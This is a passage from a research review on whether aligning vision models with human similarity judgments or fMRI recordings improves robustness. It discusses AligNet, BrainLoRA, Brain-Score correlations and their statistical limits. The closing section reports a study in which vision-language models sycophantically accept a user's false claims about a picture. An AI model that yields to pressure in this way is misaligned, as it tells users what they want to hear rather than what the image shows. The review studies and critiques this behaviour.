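A transformer trained only on AligNet, with no pretraining, did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS tests, which mostly cover broad categories. It reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, against 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size, and also fell far short on the ImageNet variants. AligNet can thus teach broad categories without pretraining, but the student needs knowledge from elsewhere to recognise renditions and hard photographs.

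Several other results suggest that the useful part of the human data is knowledge of categories rather than anything specific to human sight:

- Triplets drawn at random worked much less well than triplets built from clusters. Triplets built from ImageNet's category labels worked just as well as those from clusters.
- On a test of how similar small, distorted image patches look to people, AligNet barely changed the models' scores. DINOv1 got worse on part of it.
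- The team found 200 pairs of pictures on which the human-fitted and unadjusted versions of a ViT-B disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was while ignoring superficial appearance. Every participant sided with the human-fitted version overall. The unadjusted one seemed to separate pictures of the same thing by colour or style.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 chat model, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the broad Levels triplets without any such fine-tuning. One person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. Much of this structure can evidently be learned from language.

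The human answers could still be useful. Fine-tuning students directly on the THINGS answers usually lowered their accuracy, probably because 1,854 pictures are too few, so the teacher may help mainly by spreading a small amount of human knowledge over a million pictures. A sharper test would be to fit the teacher to distances in WordNet, the hand-built hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's categories, instead of to people's choices. Attias and colleagues made a similar substitution when they replaced mouse recordings with pixel similarities. If a WordNet teacher worked as well, the benefit would come from a category system that anyone could write down, and the case for calling AligNet a biological prior would be very weak.

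### Brain recordings in models of up to 104 billion parameters

Recordings avoid that ambiguity to some extent, because they measure the visual system's responses and not a considered opinion. The study by Ying and colleagues, from October 2026, used them on by far the largest models. Their method, BrainLoRA, predicts fMRI responses with the low-rank adaptation mentioned earlier, which replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

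W = W₀ + BA

where only the long, thin matrices B and A change during training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 16 (the rank used here) have about 131,000 trainable values, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. This suits brain data, which are far too scarce to retrain billions of weights. Adjusting all 20 billion weights in the part of the model they used worked no better than the adapters.

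The recordings came from four people watching the television series *Friends*. A readout predicted activity in 1,000 brain regions from the model's response to the video, sound and transcript. Ying and colleagues tested nine models with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. Adaptation raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in all nine, by 0.032 to 0.066. In their main model, Qwen3-Omni, the correlation rose from 0.287 to 0.322 on an unseen season and from 0.187 to 0.222 on unfamiliar films.

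Shifting the fMRI recordings out of step with the episodes eliminated the gain, so it depends on matching the brain responses to what was being watched. This result is clearer than the one from Guo and colleagues' small EEG-trained networks, which gained some robustness even from shuffled recordings. About 97% of the gain carried over to a person whose data had not been used to train the adapters.

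But all of these are gains in predicting brain activity. Ying and colleagues call the unfamiliar films "out-of-distribution", meaning that they are new material for the brain-prediction task, not corrupted or redrawn pictures. Their main experiments don't test image classification, corruptions or attacks. The adaptation may also have changed vision only a little, since the contribution of sound to the predictions, averaged over brain regions, rose by 39% and that of video by only 5%.

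Testing robustness would take fairly little extra work. Researchers could discard the brain readout, attach the same image classifier to the original model, the adapted model and the model trained on shifted recordings, and compare all three on corrupted and adversarial images. The model trained on shifted recordings would control for the extra training.

No published study appears to have tuned CLIP or DINO on brain recordings and then tested it on corruptions or attacks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reported that apparently nobody had trained a network to imitate neural data at scale and then measured its adversarial robustness. It could cite only studies that added neural data to the training of image classifiers. More recent work comes closer but does not fill this gap. Ying and colleagues note that a smaller vision transformer with low-rank adapters won a 2023 contest in predicting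 brain activity. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* credits a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues with improving generalization across visual categories by matching the structure of fMRI responses, which is different from improving resistance to corruptions or attacks.

### Correlations between alignment and robustness

Because there are so few experiments, researchers have looked for a link between alignment and robustness among existing models. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, the public leaderboard, and tested them against AutoAttack at ℓ∞ limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These limits are lower than usual, which kept many models' accuracy from falling to zero.

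Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average behavioural alignment explained 7.1% at the weakest attack limit and was not significantly related to accuracy at the others. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks. The best predictors included V1 and V2 responses to natural textures and several measures of shape bias. However, with 106 benchmarks tested at three limits, about 16 of the 318 correlations would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance if no relationship existed.

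Even a strong correlation between brain alignment and robustness would not show that making a model more brain-like makes it more robust, because one training method can improve both. For example, adversarial training improved resistance to attack and some brain-alignment scores in experiments by Berrios and Deza and, across two fMRI datasets, by Bok and colleagues. However, Qian and colleagues found no such gain in alignment with monkey recordings.

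Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out all seven VOneNets, which would not run under AutoAttack. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness. That is possible, but the failed runs don't show it, and Dapello and colleagues' stronger attacks on the VOneNet lowered its accuracy by only a few points at 1/255. The omission matters because the VOneNets' built-in V1 made them the closest thing in the collection to an experiment.

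Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested 12 open vision-language models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's frozen image encoder predicted fMRI responses from eight people. They then tested each model for sycophancy, which here means giving in when a user presses it to accept something false about a picture, for example that an object in plain view is not there. Each model was given 6,400 two-turn conversations of this kind.

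Overall brain alignment had no significant relationship with sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). For the early visual areas V1 to V3, the correlation was −0.441, so models with closer early-visual alignment tended to give in less. Shah and colleagues call this reliable because a bootstrap confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero and because the correlation stayed negative whichever model they removed. But with only 12 models, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.15. Shah and colleagues also correlated alignment in six brain regions with sycophancy under five kinds of pressure. One of the 30 correlations was significant, for pressure from users who denied that something existed (r = −0.597, p = 0.040), but chance alone would produce one or two.

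The title says that early visual alignment "shields" models from manipulation, which the study cannot establish. The models came from six families and differed in size, training data and how their developers trained them to respond to users, any of which could affect both scores. The study also applied pressure only through text and left the images unaltered, so a model that resisted the pressure could still misread a blurred or adversarially altered image. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to change the V1–V3 alignment of one encoder, keep the language model and its training the same, and repeat the conversations.
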